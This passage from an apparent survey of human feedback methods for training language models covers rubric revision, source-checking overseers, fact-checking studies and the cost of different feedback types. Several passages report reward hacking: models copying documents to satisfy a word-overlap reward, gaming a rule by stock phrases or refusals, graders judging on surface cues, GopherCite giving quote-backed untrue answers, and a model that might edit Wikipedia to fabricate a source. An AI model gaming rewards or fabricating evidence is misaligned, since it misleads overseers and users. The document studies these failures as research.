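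To fix this, Meta revised the instructions for writing rubrics until the experts' sections scored higher. On papers set aside for checking, the experts' sections were 4.2 points behind at first and 2.76 points ahead after seven rounds. The whole check used 52 sections from 13 papers. Meta then trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on the new rubrics. It scored 9.60 for paper sections, on a scale where human writing counts as 10.

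The study includes only 38 human judgements. The researchers, judging sections of their own papers, preferred the trained model to the untrained one 16 times to 2. For stories, people preferred it 19 times to 1. None of the judgements compared the trained model with an expert, so the 9.60 score depends entirely on a model grader and Meta's own rubrics. For Wikipedia articles, training raised the model's score only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 7.9.

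The method also assumes that the expert's section is always better, much as DITTO does with demonstrations. Each pair is in effect a preference label, and the revised rubric is an attempt to state the reason for that preference.

Even a reasonable criterion can go wrong when a model is trained on it. The easiest way to satisfy rule 7 is to add "in France" to every remark about tax, or to stop discussing tax even with people who ask about it. Nagori (2026), in *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, produced a similar failure in models that answer questions from documents. The reward was a simple measure of word overlap, used in place of criteria such as faithfulness to the document, and the models learned to copy the document instead of answering. On questions about medical research, they stated the right answer 21% of the time, down from 51% before training. A grader without the correct answers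 would still have rated the copies as highly faithful. A penalty for bad formatting, a common defence against gaming, raised the rate of copying from 27% to 99%.

A grader can also reach the right verdict for a poor reason. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 19 models choose between pairs of answers and explain their choices, then compared the models' reasons with those of human annotators. In one case, the user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for something called Tips. The annotators faulted the worse answer for exceeding the limit and omitting the name. OpenAI's o3-mini chose the same winner, but it praised the emojis and a heading that read "Under 100 Characters", without checking the length.

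Even the best models matched only about 40% of the human reasons. That figure is a little harsh, because a sound reason that the annotator had not thought of earned nothing, and models could give five reasons where people had given up to seven. Still, the human reasons proved useful for training. The team rewarded a judge with:

reward = match with the human reasons × (1 if the verdict is right, 0 if it is wrong)

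Training on reasons as well as the verdict beat training on the verdict alone by 3 points on one test of judging and 7 on another. The reasons came from comments that people had written for the HelpSteer3 project and a model had split into checklists.

### Vague rules, conflicting rules and their authors

Rule 7 is less precise than it looks. It leaves unclear whether an answer must repeat that the user lives in Germany when the user has already said so, and whether "interest is often taxed" is a claim about tax. Two careful overseers could disagree about both, and the model would then learn an inconsistent rule from their labels.

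Rules can also conflict, for instance when naming the country takes an answer over its word limit. In Constitutional AI, each judgement used a single principle, so no judge had to weigh two of them, and the reward model learned some average of the principles. A rubric settles conflicts through its weights, and the Model Spec through its ranking. VentureBeat's *Why DeepMind isn't deploying its new AI chatbot* quotes Geoffrey Irving, one of Sparrow's developers, who expected to need a hierarchy with general rules at the top and "a lot of detail about particular cases" below.

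Somebody has to choose the rules. Bai and colleagues picked their 16 principles fairly casually, for research, and thought a wider group should redo them. DeepMind wanted policy makers, social scientists, ethicists and affected groups to help write Sparrow's rules. Mu and colleagues assume that the relevant people have already agreed on a policy. Written rules have a clear advantage over preference labels because outsiders can read a rule and object to it, while nobody can read 100,000 labels and work out what standards they reflect. But outsiders can't tell from the text alone how a grader interprets each rule or how much weight it gets, and those choices can matter as much as the wording.

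### Correcting the rule instead of the label

When a grader misapplies a rule, an overseer can fix that one verdict or fix the rule. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested fixing the rules in a codebook, a document that defines a set of labels and explains when to use each. Two education experts had already spent six months refining this codebook, which had 29 labels for what tutors do in mathematics lessons, such as using particular teaching strategies.

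The team went back to the first version and had six models apply it to 6,595 remarks by tutors. Where the models disagreed most, they reasoned, the rules were probably unclear. They then tried three ways of using the experts' time on those cases. To test each codebook, the six models used it to label 4,032 other remarks that the experts had already labelled:

| How the codebook was revised | Time per expert | Agreement with the experts' labels |
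|---|---|---|
| First version, no revision | | 53.4% |
| A model rewrote it alone | None | 53.1% |
| Experts checked and edited a model's proposed changes | 53 minutes | 52.0–53.7% |
| Experts answered questions about unclear rules, and a model rewrote it | 3.0 hours | 55.2–60.5% |
| Experts labelled hard cases and gave reasons, and a model rewrote it | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
| Experts revised it themselves over six months | About 300 hours, including labelling | 57.8% |

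The experts achieved almost nothing by editing the rules directly. They helped far more when they judged a difficult case and explained their judgement, and a model turned the explanation into a rule. Their 120 labelled cases led to about 460 more correct labels in the test set than the first version gave. A preference label or a corrected answer has no such direct effect on cases the overseer never saw.

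The experts put in more work than the three hours of help suggest, since they had already spent six months studying the material. The test may also have made their own final codebook look worse than it was, because they never updated labels they had already agreed on when the rules changed. The evidence comes from one project with two experts. Even with the best codebook, the models' labels differed from the experts' on more than a third of the remarks.

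For rule 7, an overseer might receive a handful of tax answers that graders disagree about and write about one of them, "This is fine, because the user already said they live in Germany." A model could turn that reason into an exception to the rule, so that every later answer of the same kind would get the right verdict. If the reason were wrong, the exception would cause errors in just as many answers.

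## What changes when overseers can look things up?

An overseer who knows no tax law can check that the savings answer names a country, but can't tell whether the interest is tax-free. The tax authority's website might settle that in a minute. Without it, an overseer choosing between "it is tax-free" and "your bank will deduct tax" has to pick whichever sounds more plausible, and the model is trained on that choice in the same way as any other.

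Plausibility is a poor guide to whether what a model writes is true. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model. The model argued either for or against the theory. It could substantially raise or lower belief, although arguing against the theory more often changed belief by a large amount. People rated the model as more informative when it argued for the conspiracy. Later corrections reversed the effect on belief. These people were not labelling training data, but a preference label can record the same kind of impression, and usually nobody corrects it later.

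### A browser for people and models

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), an early attempt at a solution from OpenAI, gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser and trained it to answer questions, mostly from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. At each step the model read the question and part of the current page, then issued one command, such as searching, following a link, scrolling or quoting a passage. The program saved each quoted passage with the page's title and domain. After browsing, the model wrote its answer using the question and the saved passages.

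GPT-3 had not been trained on these commands, so contractors demonstrated them by answering questions in a graphical version of the same browser. The team collected about 6,200 demonstrations, at around 15 minutes each, and fine-tuned the model on them. Contractors also compared about 21,500 pairs of the model's answers, each shown with its references, at around 10 minutes per pair. At those rates, the two datasets took roughly 5,100 hours.

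The comparisons were slow because the full procedure had several steps before the final choice:

1. Read the first answer and rate how trustworthy its references are.
2. Mark how well supported and how relevant each claim is.
3. Do the same for the second answer.
4. Compare the answers on unsupported information, usefulness and coherence, then give an overall verdict.

The team thought researching the claims would be difficult and subjective, so contractors did not have to do it themselves. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. Two contractors agreed on the overall verdict 73% of the time, counting it as half an agreement when one chose a tie and the other had a preference.

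Training used only the overall verdict and ignored the difference between "better" and "much better". The team also tried training the reward model to predict some of the other marks, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy. The source checking therefore affected the model only through ordinary preference labels, given by people who had seen the evidence.

In the strongest set-up, the largest model wrote 64 answers and the reward model picked one. People preferred the chosen answer to a single answer from the model trained only on demonstrations 68% of the time, and to the contractors' own answers 56% of the time. We would not expect a model to outperform people just by imitating them, so the second result probably depended on the comparisons used to train the reward model. In another test, new contractors preferred the system's answers to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the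 time. The team removed the references from the answers and asked these contractors to check doubtful claims with a search engine.

An answer can be preferred to others and still be false. *TruthfulQA* (2021) tests truthfulness with 817 questions, many of which invite a popular misconception. People answered 94% of them truthfully. The best version of GPT-3 answered 58% truthfully, partly because it often replied "I have no comment", which counts as truthful. WebGPT nearly always tried to answer, and 75% of its answers were truthful and 54% were both truthful and informative. But it sometimes quoted very unreliable sources, and in one answer it wrote that wishes can come true "by the power of thought".

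### A quotation beside the answer

A few months before Sparrow, DeepMind tried to make the evidence quicker to check. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) built GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter model that gives a short answer with one quotation from a web page. The program sends the question to Google and passes text from the results to the model. While the model writes the quotation, the program allows only text that matches the page exactly, so the model can't invent a quotation, although it can choose a bad one.

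Raters saw each answer with its quotation and the title of the page the quotation came from. They did not see the web address, and the team told them not to search for anything. They marked an answer as plausible if it was a reasonable reply to the question, and as supported if the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. They then chose the better of two answers. The team kept only raters who agreed with the researchers at least 85% of the time, and 24 of the first 100 candidates met that standard.

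The team fine-tuned the model on about 5,000 of its own answers that raters had judged both plausible and supported. It also used 33,242 comparisons to train a reward model to predict which answer raters preferred and whether each answer was plausible and supported. Like the raters, the reward model received the quotation but not the rest of the page.

This is the share of answers that raters found both plausible and supported, with margins of error of about 6 to 8 points:

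| Method | Short factual questions | Questions asking for an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on approved answers | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Fine-tuning, reward model picks the best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward model picks the best of 64 (short) or 16 (explanations) | 74.8% | 66.9% |
| Answers and evidence chosen by people | 83.5% | |

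The reward model's scores could also determine when the system should answer "I don't know". When the system answered only the 70% of questions where its answers scored highest, the share of good answers rose above 90% for short questions and above 80% for explanations.

GopherCite's results on *TruthfulQA* were much worse. Raters found 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported, but other raters, who compared the answers with a list of correct ones, judged only 22.4% to be true. The original model, which gave no quotations, scored 31.0% on truth, partly because it avoided more questions. The share of answers that were both true and informative was similar, at 21.2% for the original model and 22.2% for GopherCite.

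When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page that gave the company's slogan. Raters marked the answer as supported, although their comments suggest they knew such answers weren't literally true. Menick and colleagues point out that the format encourages this mistake. The model can't support a true answer with a quote if no page says that Red Bull does not make people grow wings.

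### True, supported or reliable

An overseer who checks evidence may be judging whether the claim is true, whether the source supports it or whether the source is reliable. These judgements can come apart. Suppose the user's country exempted savings interest from tax until last year and now taxes it:

| Claim | Evidence | Source supports claim | Source reliable | Claim true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
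| The interest is tax-free | A bank's advertisement: "Earn tax-free interest" | Yes | No | No |
| The interest is tax-free | An old page from the tax authority, which lists the exemption | Yes | Yes, when written | No |
| The interest is tax-free | The tax authority's current page on pensions | No | Yes | No |
| The interest is taxed | A forum post: "They tax everything now" | Barely | No | Yes |

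GopherCite's raters mainly judged whether the quoted evidence supported the answer, so they might have accepted the advertisement. WebGPT's contractors also rated how far they trusted the source and would probably have rejected it. Both groups might have accepted the old page from the tax authority. To catch that error, an overseer has to check the page's date and whether the law has changed since.

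A model can cite sources and still give an out-of-date answer. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a search assistant for the Chinese social platform RedNote. In January 2026 a user asked when they could hear a certain song for free. An earlier version of the assistant recommended a radio premiere on 27 August 2025, citing sources that had been correct when written. The newly trained version treated the premiere as over and suggested video sites and music apps.

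A quotation from a current, reliable source can also mislead. Menick and colleagues give the example of an answer that cites one study but not several failed attempts to replicate it. Nakano and colleagues warn that their training rewards references that overseers find convincing, even if those references do not fairly represent the evidence. They add that a model able to fill in web forms could edit Wikipedia to create a source for its claim. WebGPT could not do this because it could only search and follow links.

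Both teams suggest debate as a remedy for selective quotation, where a model looks for evidence against a claim as well as for it. Neither team tested debate, but a later experiment tried a simple version.

### Reading passages or reading an explanation

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave 80 crowdworkers claims that other people had written from Wikipedia to fool fact-checkers. Half of the claims were true. One group saw only the claims, while three others also saw ten Wikipedia passages per claim, an explanation by ChatGPT, or both. A fifth group saw two ChatGPT arguments side by side, one that the claim was true and one that it was false. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) had read the same ten passages and judged 78% of the claims correctly.

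The passages and the explanations helped about equally overall. Accuracy was 59% with the claim alone, 73% with passages and 74% with an explanation. Reading an explanation took 1.0 minutes per claim, compared with 2.5 for the passages. But the results depended heavily on whether ChatGPT's explanation was right:

| What people saw | Accuracy where the explanation was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
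|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

When the explanation was wrong, people who read it did worse than guessing. Some said it had looked convincing because it quoted the passages, even where the quotations or the reasoning were wrong. Giving people the passages along with the explanation did not reliably fix this, and reading both took longer than reading the passages alone.

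Showing both sides reduced people's reliance on wrong explanations, but it also made them less accurate where the single explanation had been right. Overall, it was no better than showing the passages. A model may also invent support for a false claim when asked to defend it. When ChatGPT was asked to argue that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins, it wrote that he did, although he ranked fifth.

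An overseer labelling training data should therefore probably read the passages, despite the extra time. Newer fact-checking experiments by Jain and colleagues partly support this. Quotations shown without a model's verdict helped people in the first study, but not when the team repeated it.

The passages included all the necessary evidence for 81.5% of the claims, and people were less accurate on the rest. One participant found only a couple of tours in the passages on the Bee Gees, yet accepted the false claim that the band had toured eleven times. People who read passages were also more confident than those who read explanations, even when they were wrong. The time people spent on a claim was hardly related to whether they judged it correctly, so giving overseers more time may not help much.

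Si and colleagues chose the passages for the participants, so their experiment can't show how often people searching alone would stop at the first page that seems to answer the question, such as the bank's advertisement. Asking for a second, independent source might help, but they did not test that.

### Documents on the overseer's screen

Several recent projects give overseers the relevant documents instead of having them search. At RedNote, the annotation screen shows the user's question, the model's account of what the user wants, the posts it retrieved and the candidate answers. Experts score each answer on criteria such as factual grounding, then rank the answers.

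The team also divides annotators into two groups to limit the influence of the model's reasoning. One group sees only the question and the answer, as a user would. The other also sees the automatic grader's reasoning and the cited evidence, which can expose a false claim that reads well. If the groups disagree, senior experts decide. Wu and colleagues do not report how often the groups disagreed or which was right more often, figures that would have shown what access to the evidence adds.

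The experts' scores help calibrate model graders, which then supply the reward for training:

reward = U × [product of (sᵢ + 0.01) / 1.01]^(1/m)

Each sᵢ is a score from 0 to 1 on one of m basic requirements, such as making no unsupported claims. U is a weighted average of other qualities, such as usefulness and brevity. The team lists nine basic requirements. If an answer completely fails one and fully meets the other eight, the part in brackets comes to about 0.60. An answer about savings with an invented tax claim and a U of 0.9 would then score 0.54, slightly higher than the score of a fully grounded but dull answer with a U of 0.5.

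To judge an AI agent, overseers often need to see the policy it was meant to follow. If a customer-service agent refuses to rebook a flight, the conversation alone may not show whether it failed the customer or followed the airline's rules. In *PADMÉ*, Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) gave six annotators the agent's policy, which ran from 926 to 3,715 words, and a description of its tools, along with two conversations to compare. Annotators judged which conversation was better on friendliness, clarity or solving the customer's problem. Two annotators judging the same pair agreed 67.6% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. That is low for people with the same documents, but a policy doesn't establish which agent was friendlier.

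For *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), AI researchers, students and medical experts looked for false statements in answers to patients' questions. They could search the internet and skip any answer they still couldn't judge, which keeps some guesses out of the data. For *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026), clinicians and medical students compared extracted recommendations with the original guidelines and scored each 0, 0.5 or 1. This checks only whether the guideline contains the recommendation, so an accurate copy of outdated advice would still score 1.

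Applying a guideline to a patient is far slower. For *CancerGUIDE* (2025), 13 oncologists read 121 sets of patient notes, averaging about 55,000 characters, and used cancer guidelines to choose a treatment. Each case took an average of 46.5 minutes and cost nearly $390 at the reported rate of $500 an hour. In the 11 cases that two oncologists handled, they chose the same treatment only about 64% of the time. This small sample suggests that doctors using the same guideline can still disagree, perhaps because they have to find and interpret the relevant facts in a long record.

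The oncologists labelled treatments rather than correcting a model's answers, and the study did not compare them with oncologists working without the guidelines. It therefore shows how much effort it takes to consult documents, but not how much doing so improves accuracy.

One way to save time is to send experts mainly the doubtful cases. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) warns that even experts get tired and overlook things when they read long clinical trial plans. In that project, people and models produced annotations, and a separate model reconciled them. Experts then reviewed the cases where that model had low confidence, plus a random sample of the rest. Without the random sample, no expert would see the mistakes the model made with high confidence.

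### When the overseer has the page and the model does not

Giving an overseer access to sources improves the training signal, but the finished model does not have those sources and must answer from memory. An overseer might read the tax authority's page and correct the savings answer. If the model never learned the tax rule, the correction may teach it to make confident claims about tax, as Gekhman and colleagues' results suggest. If the law changes, the label becomes wrong. The people who commented on answers for HelpSteer3 could search the web, but that did not keep a model's facts up to date.

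A model that searches when it answers can read the current version of a page, but it may still choose the wrong page or misread the right one. Nakano and colleagues warn that citations can also make users trust a mistake more. Search does not help overseers who cannot check the result. GopherCite could search the web while its raters saw only the quotation, and it learned to give answers that the quotation supported, whether or not they were true.

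Showing the overseer everything the model retrieved helps catch some of these errors. If the model retrieved the tax authority's current page but misread it, the overseer can see the mistake. If the model retrieved only the old page, the overseer may accept the exemption too, and will discover the change in the law only by searching independently.

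## Which kind of feedback gives the better model for an hour of human work?

Overseers can spend an hour checking sources, labelling preferences, writing demonstrations or editing answers. To find out which use of the hour gives the best model, a study would have to start from the same model and prompts, give the same people equal time for each kind of feedback, and test the results in the same way. It would also need a second run with equal numbers of training pairs, because some kinds of feedback produce several pairs in the time another takes to produce one. Without that run, nobody could tell whether one model was better because its training pairs were better or because it had more of them.

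Hardly any study does all this. In *Let Me Teach You*, Borges, Tandon and colleagues (2023) complained that researchers who use written feedback each start from their own idea of what makes it useful, which prevents systematic comparison. Metz and colleagues compared six kinds of feedback, including ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections, and found that no kind was best everywhere. But a program generated the feedback, the models controlled simulated robots and cars, and the study matched the number of records instead of the time people would need to produce them.

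In the Reddit summary experiment, which Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) also describe in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, the same worker did all three tasks for each post, but the team did not give the tasks equal time or use their results in the same way.

### Marking passages as well as picking a winner

A more recent method adds only a little work to ordinary preference labelling. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, 2025) had Llama 3.1 8B answer demanding questions about documents such as news articles and restaurant reviews. Four annotators read pairs of answers, highlighted passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons from a list, and then chose the better answer in each pair. In the savings answer, an annotator might highlight "add 0.05" as factually wrong and "it is tax-free" as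 unnecessary.

The same Llama model then rewrote each answer in steps, fixing one disliked passage at a time from left to right. The 277 annotated answers produced 1,303 steps, and each step gave a training pair in which the newer version is preferred to the older one.

The team trained copies of the model on different kinds of pairs, and four people compared the copies' answers to 40 new prompts. The results are Elo scores, which chess players also use. They come from the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale, so that a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons:

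| Training | Pairs | Elo, human judges | Elo, model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1383 | 1355 |
| Fine-tuning on the finished rewrites | | 1377 | 1353 |
| Ordinary preference pairs | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
| Original against a version with one fix | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original against the finished rewrite | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
| Stepwise pairs, cut to the same number | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
| All stepwise pairs | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

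The full procedure took 455 seconds per pair of answers, only 9% more than the 419 seconds for a plain comparison, presumably because careful reading takes up most of the time in both. A plain comparison gives one training pair, while the full procedure gives an average of 10.4, one from the choice itself and 4.7 from the steps for each answer. The full procedure therefore takes 44 seconds per training pair, which is more than nine times as fast as plain comparison.

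But this figure overstates the method's efficiency, because the pairs from one answer are successive versions of the same text, so they overlap heavily and each adds little. Cutting the stepwise pairs from 1,303 to 277 lowered performance by only 14 Elo points, well within the margin of error. Using a single pair per answer, the original against the finished rewrite, lowered it by 22. If we count one pair per answer, the procedure gives two pairs in 455 seconds, or one every 228 seconds, which is still almost twice as fast as a plain comparison. CH-Wang and colleagues themselves warn against simply counting pairs.

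The 169-point lead in quality over ordinary preference pairs is promising but imprecise. It means winning about 73% of comparisons, but with only 263 human judgements, the margin of error runs from 4 to 247 points, or 51% to 81% of comparisons. When the model judge compared answers to 138 prompts, the gap was 253 points, with a much smaller margin of error.

The comparison also favours the new method because the team fine-tuned its model on the finished rewrites before training on rewrites, a step that the model trained on ordinary preference pairs skipped. On its own the step did not help (1377 against 1383), so it probably does not explain the gap, although it may have prepared the model for the pairs that followed. More importantly, the team did not test letting the model rewrite its answers without any human marks, so some of the gain may come from the rewriting itself.

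Annotators agreed moderately on which answer was better (0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) but hardly at all on which passages to mark. The team argues that the low agreement on passages isn't real disagreement, because nobody had to mark every good or bad passage. That is plausible, but it also means the training data depends heavily on who read each answer.

### Six minutes either way

An older experiment comes closer to a fair test. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had the same workers do two tasks, each taking about six minutes per question. In one, they marked a single answer for irrelevant text, claims that the supplied passages did not support, and missing information. In the other, they compared four answers. The team trained a separate reward model for each type of error, so that reinforcement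 learning could penalise the sentence at fault rather than the whole answer.

When people compared the trained models' overall quality on 200 questions, they preferred the model trained on marked errors in 30.5% of cases and the model trained on preferences in 24.5%, a lead of 61 to 49 that could easily be due to chance. The model trained on marked errors had a clearer advantage on the faults that workers had marked. Its answers contained fewer factual errors, and they were more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%.

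The study also allows a rough comparison with demonstrations, which took about 15 minutes each to write. Writing answers to all 3,853 training questions would take about 960 hours. The model trained on marked errors needed 1,000 written answers to start with and error marking for the remaining questions, which would take about 535 hours in all. Its answers were still more factual than those of a model fine-tuned on the full set of written answers. Both models were versions of T5-large, which is very small by today's standards.

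Here the workers agreed more about errors than about which answer was better, although they rarely highlighted exactly the same words. This result probably differs from CH-Wang and colleagues' because these workers checked answers against supplied passages for three defined faults, while CH-Wang's annotators marked whatever they liked or disliked.

### When the two answers are nearly the same

Corrections produce pairs of answers that differ by only a few words, and DPO can work badly on such pairs. When CH-Wang and colleagues used DPO on their stepwise pairs, training sometimes broke down completely.

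This happens because the DPO loss depends only on how the better answer's probability has changed relative to the worse one's. Suppose training halves the probability of the better answer and cuts that of the worse one to a tenth. With β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.62, even though the model now gives the better answer half as often. The lost probability goes to other text, which may be worse than either answer. Researchers call this likelihood displacement. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that chosen and rejected answers both became less probable on average.

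It is more likely when the two answers are similar. Suppose one version of the savings answer says "add 0.05" and the other "multiply by 1.05", and both continue with "The interest is 315.25." DPO trains the model to make that last sentence less probable after "add" and more probable after "multiply". If the model represents the two openings in almost the same way, the two adjustments work against each other, and the sentence may become less probable after both.

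*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) proves that this kind of similarity inside the model causes the effect. The number of changed words did not predict the effect in the paper's more general experiments, so a small edit is not always dangerous. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found a related effect, in which raising the probability of one answer also raised that of close paraphrases.

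Pairs of nearly identical answers should also have an advantage. *DCRM* (2025) proposes that training works better when useful differences make up a large share of the differences between two answers, as they do when only the mistake has changed. The problem may therefore lie more in the loss function than in the pairs. CH-Wang and colleagues tried four loss functions on each kind of pair, and one designed for very similar answers worked best for all the rewrites. Adding a fine-tuning loss, as Misra and colleagues did with user edits, also raises the better answer's probability, which may be why it helped so much with summaries.

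### Predicting a vote from a vote

*Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* suggests that scores and written comments add little to a person's choice between two answers. It used HelpSteer3 data, in which several people judged each pair of answers, scored the difference and wrote comments. The paper used a simple classifier to predict the majority's choice from one person's choice, then from their choice and score, and finally from their choice, score and comments. The choice alone supplied most of the information.

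Using the majority's choice as the target gives preference labels an advantage over comments, because the label the classifier sees is one of the votes that decide the majority. Even if three people chose by tossing coins, each would match the majority 75% of the time, because a person is outvoted only when both of the others choose the opposite.

The classifier also received the comments in compressed form, as 384 numbers from a small language model. These might preserve the general meaning of "you added 0.05 instead of multiplying" but probably not the figure. When the target was the strength of the preference instead of its direction, comments added 0.89 bits of information beyond the choice itself, but almost none when the researchers shuffled them between annotators. According to the survey, the value of each kind of feedback depends on the objective.

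### Ranking, editing or steering

Developers who want good answers to train on can have people rank several drafts and keep the best, or edit one draft until it is good enough. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose a third way in *onPanda*. The overseer reads until the first wrong word, then picks a replacement from the model's 20 most probable alternatives or types one. The program deletes everything after that point, and the model continues from the correction. In the savings answer, the overseer would replace "add" with "multiply", and the model would then rewrite the rest of the calculation.

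The team, mostly at the Chinese company StepFun, timed three annotators on 21 image descriptions. Each annotator used all three methods, on different prompts:

| | Ranking four answers | Editing | Correcting and continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per prompt | 336 s | 681 s | 330 s |
| Mean time per prompt | 684 s | 711 s | 516 s |
| Workload (0 to 10) | 5.4 | 6.8 | 3.1 |
| Prompts with a usable answer | 11 of 21 | 21 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
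| Preference pairs per prompt | 6 | 0.95 | 7.43 |
| Change in perplexity | −0.8% | +36.3% | +0.9% |
| Comparisons won, judged by GPT-5.5 | 28.6% | 54.8% | 66.7% |

Ranking is the slowest method when we include the time spent on prompts for which none of the four answers was good enough. The total time per usable answer was about 22 minutes for ranking, 12 for editing and 9 for correcting. The perplexity row shows that corrected answers also stayed close to what the model would write by itself, which should reduce the problem of training on text unlike the model's own. Edited answers were much further from the model's own writing.

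The new tool's developers ran this small study. Each method used different software, so the interface may explain some of the difference. Human judges preferred the corrected answers to the edited ones in only 54.8% of pairs. The team did not train a model on any of the results, so the study measures the effort needed to produce the data and the data's quality, but not what a model learns from it.

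### Demonstrations or preferences for the same money

In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) trained more than 1,000 models, all with fewer than 10 billion parameters. They divided budgets of 100 to 20,000 examples between demonstrations and preference pairs, first assuming that both cost the same. The tasks were writing summaries, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions and solving school mathematics problems.

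With fewer than 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations worked best. With more, a mix of demonstrations and preference pairs did better, often with a larger share of preference pairs as the number of examples grew. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter of them demonstrations did about as well as 20,000 with three quarters demonstrations.

Leaving out demonstrations did not work well, especially in mathematics. The untrained model often gave an answer without any working, and DPO penalises a model for moving far from its starting behaviour. When the team first spent less than 10% of the budget on demonstrations, mathematics scores rose by 15 to 20%.

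Raghavendra and colleagues cite earlier estimates that put the two prices close together, at $0.50 to $1.00 for a human demonstration and $0.67 for a preference label. They also simulated other price ratios, with a demonstration costing from one-fifth to ten times as much as a label. In most cases it was better to buy some demonstrations first and then spend more on preferences, unless demonstrations were much cheaper. The study shows how to split a budget, but it doesn't measure what an hour of human work achieves, because GPT-4o produced the mathematics data and judged the summaries and helpful answers.

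### People or models for the same money

Models can also supply the preference labels. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared human and model-generated preference pairs at equal cost. For each generated pair, a small model wrote a conversation with two possible final answers, and a larger model voted 32 times on which was better. These pairs cost one to two cents each, compared with an estimated $1.30 for a human pair. For the helpfulness task, $1,000 would buy 769 human pairs or about 98,000 generated ones.

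The team trained three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and a model judge compared their answers with reference answers. On helpfulness, most of the benefit from generated pairs came within the first few hundred dollars of spending, and then results levelled off. Human pairs from HelpSteer3 became competitive only at $13,000, where they beat the best generated result for two of the three models. Human pairs never caught up on summaries, where Llama 3.1 8B won 59% of comparisons after training on $13,000 of human pairs and 72% at its best with generated pairs.

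Training on a small amount of human data could make a model worse. Qwen 2.5's win rate on summaries fell from 41% before training to 20% after 230 human pairs, and recovered only after about 6,000. The way people expressed their preferences also mattered. Pairs inferred from Reddit votes, which reflect humour and visibility as well as helpfulness, left all three models worse than before training.

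Some of the advantage of generated data may come from how the team measured it. One model chose the winners for training and another judged the results, and both may favor qualities that people don't. In a check of 50 comparisons per task, the judge agreed with two of the researchers about as often as they agreed with each other, which is reassuring, though the check was small. The price of the generated data also leaves out the cost of any human feedback used to train the models that generated it. The study tested only preference pairs, so it does not show whether generated data would also beat an equal budget of human corrections or source checks.

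### Does it help to mix them?

Banerjee and colleagues found no benefit from mixing human and generated pairs. When they spent 95 to 99% of a $13,000 budget on human pairs, Llama won 52 to 56% of comparisons on summaries, less than with either source alone.

Mixing kinds of feedback looks more promising. Scheurer and colleagues got their best summaries by combining critiques with comparisons. In the budget study by Raghavendra and colleagues, demonstrations followed by preference pairs usually beat either alone. In *Constructive Large Language Models Alignment with Diverse Feedback*, an early experiment, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023) matched the kind of feedback to the difficulty of the problem, an idea they borrowed from a theory of how children learn. A student who can almost solve a problem alone needs only a hint, one who needs help benefits from seeing a better answer, and one who is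 lost may still learn from comparing two attempts.

The team had Vicuna-7B, a small open model, answer problems and sorted them by the perplexity of its answers. Easy problems got a critique, which the model used to revise its answer. Medium ones got a rewritten answer, and hard ones got a choice between two answers. All of this became preference pairs for training. Human judges then compared the resulting models with the best model trained on one kind of feedback:

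| Training method and comparison | Mixture better | Tie | Mixture worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, against preferences only | 29.7% | 54.5% | 15.9% |
| DPO, against rewritten answers only | 49.5% | 36.0% | 14.5% |

Most of the gain came from summaries. In dialogue, the model trained with reinforcement learning on the mixture won 13% of comparisons, lost 9% and tied the rest.

The results are better evidence for mixing kinds of feedback than for matching each kind to a question's difficulty. Yu and colleagues compared their mixture only with single kinds of feedback, so a random assignment of the three kinds might have done as well. Perplexity is a doubtful measure of difficulty, because a model can be confidently wrong. If it confidently makes the mistake of adding 0.05, the savings question counts as easy. GPT-3.5 wrote all the feedback, so the results don't show whether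 the same division would make good use of people's time.

### The methods side by side

The times below come from different tasks, so small differences between rows mean little. Empty cells mark what none of these studies measured.

| Method | Time | Skill needed | Agreement between people | What an auditor can see | Best evidence on quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference label | Wu and colleagues: 6 min for four answers. CH-Wang and colleagues: 7 min for two | Recognising the better answer | Scheurer and colleagues: 70% on summaries | Which answer won | Ouyang and colleagues: people preferred the result to training on demonstrations alone in 73% of comparisons |
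| Demonstration | Wu and colleagues: 15 min | Producing a good answer | | The whole target, but none of the model's mistakes | Raghavendra and colleagues: best choice below 1,000 examples |
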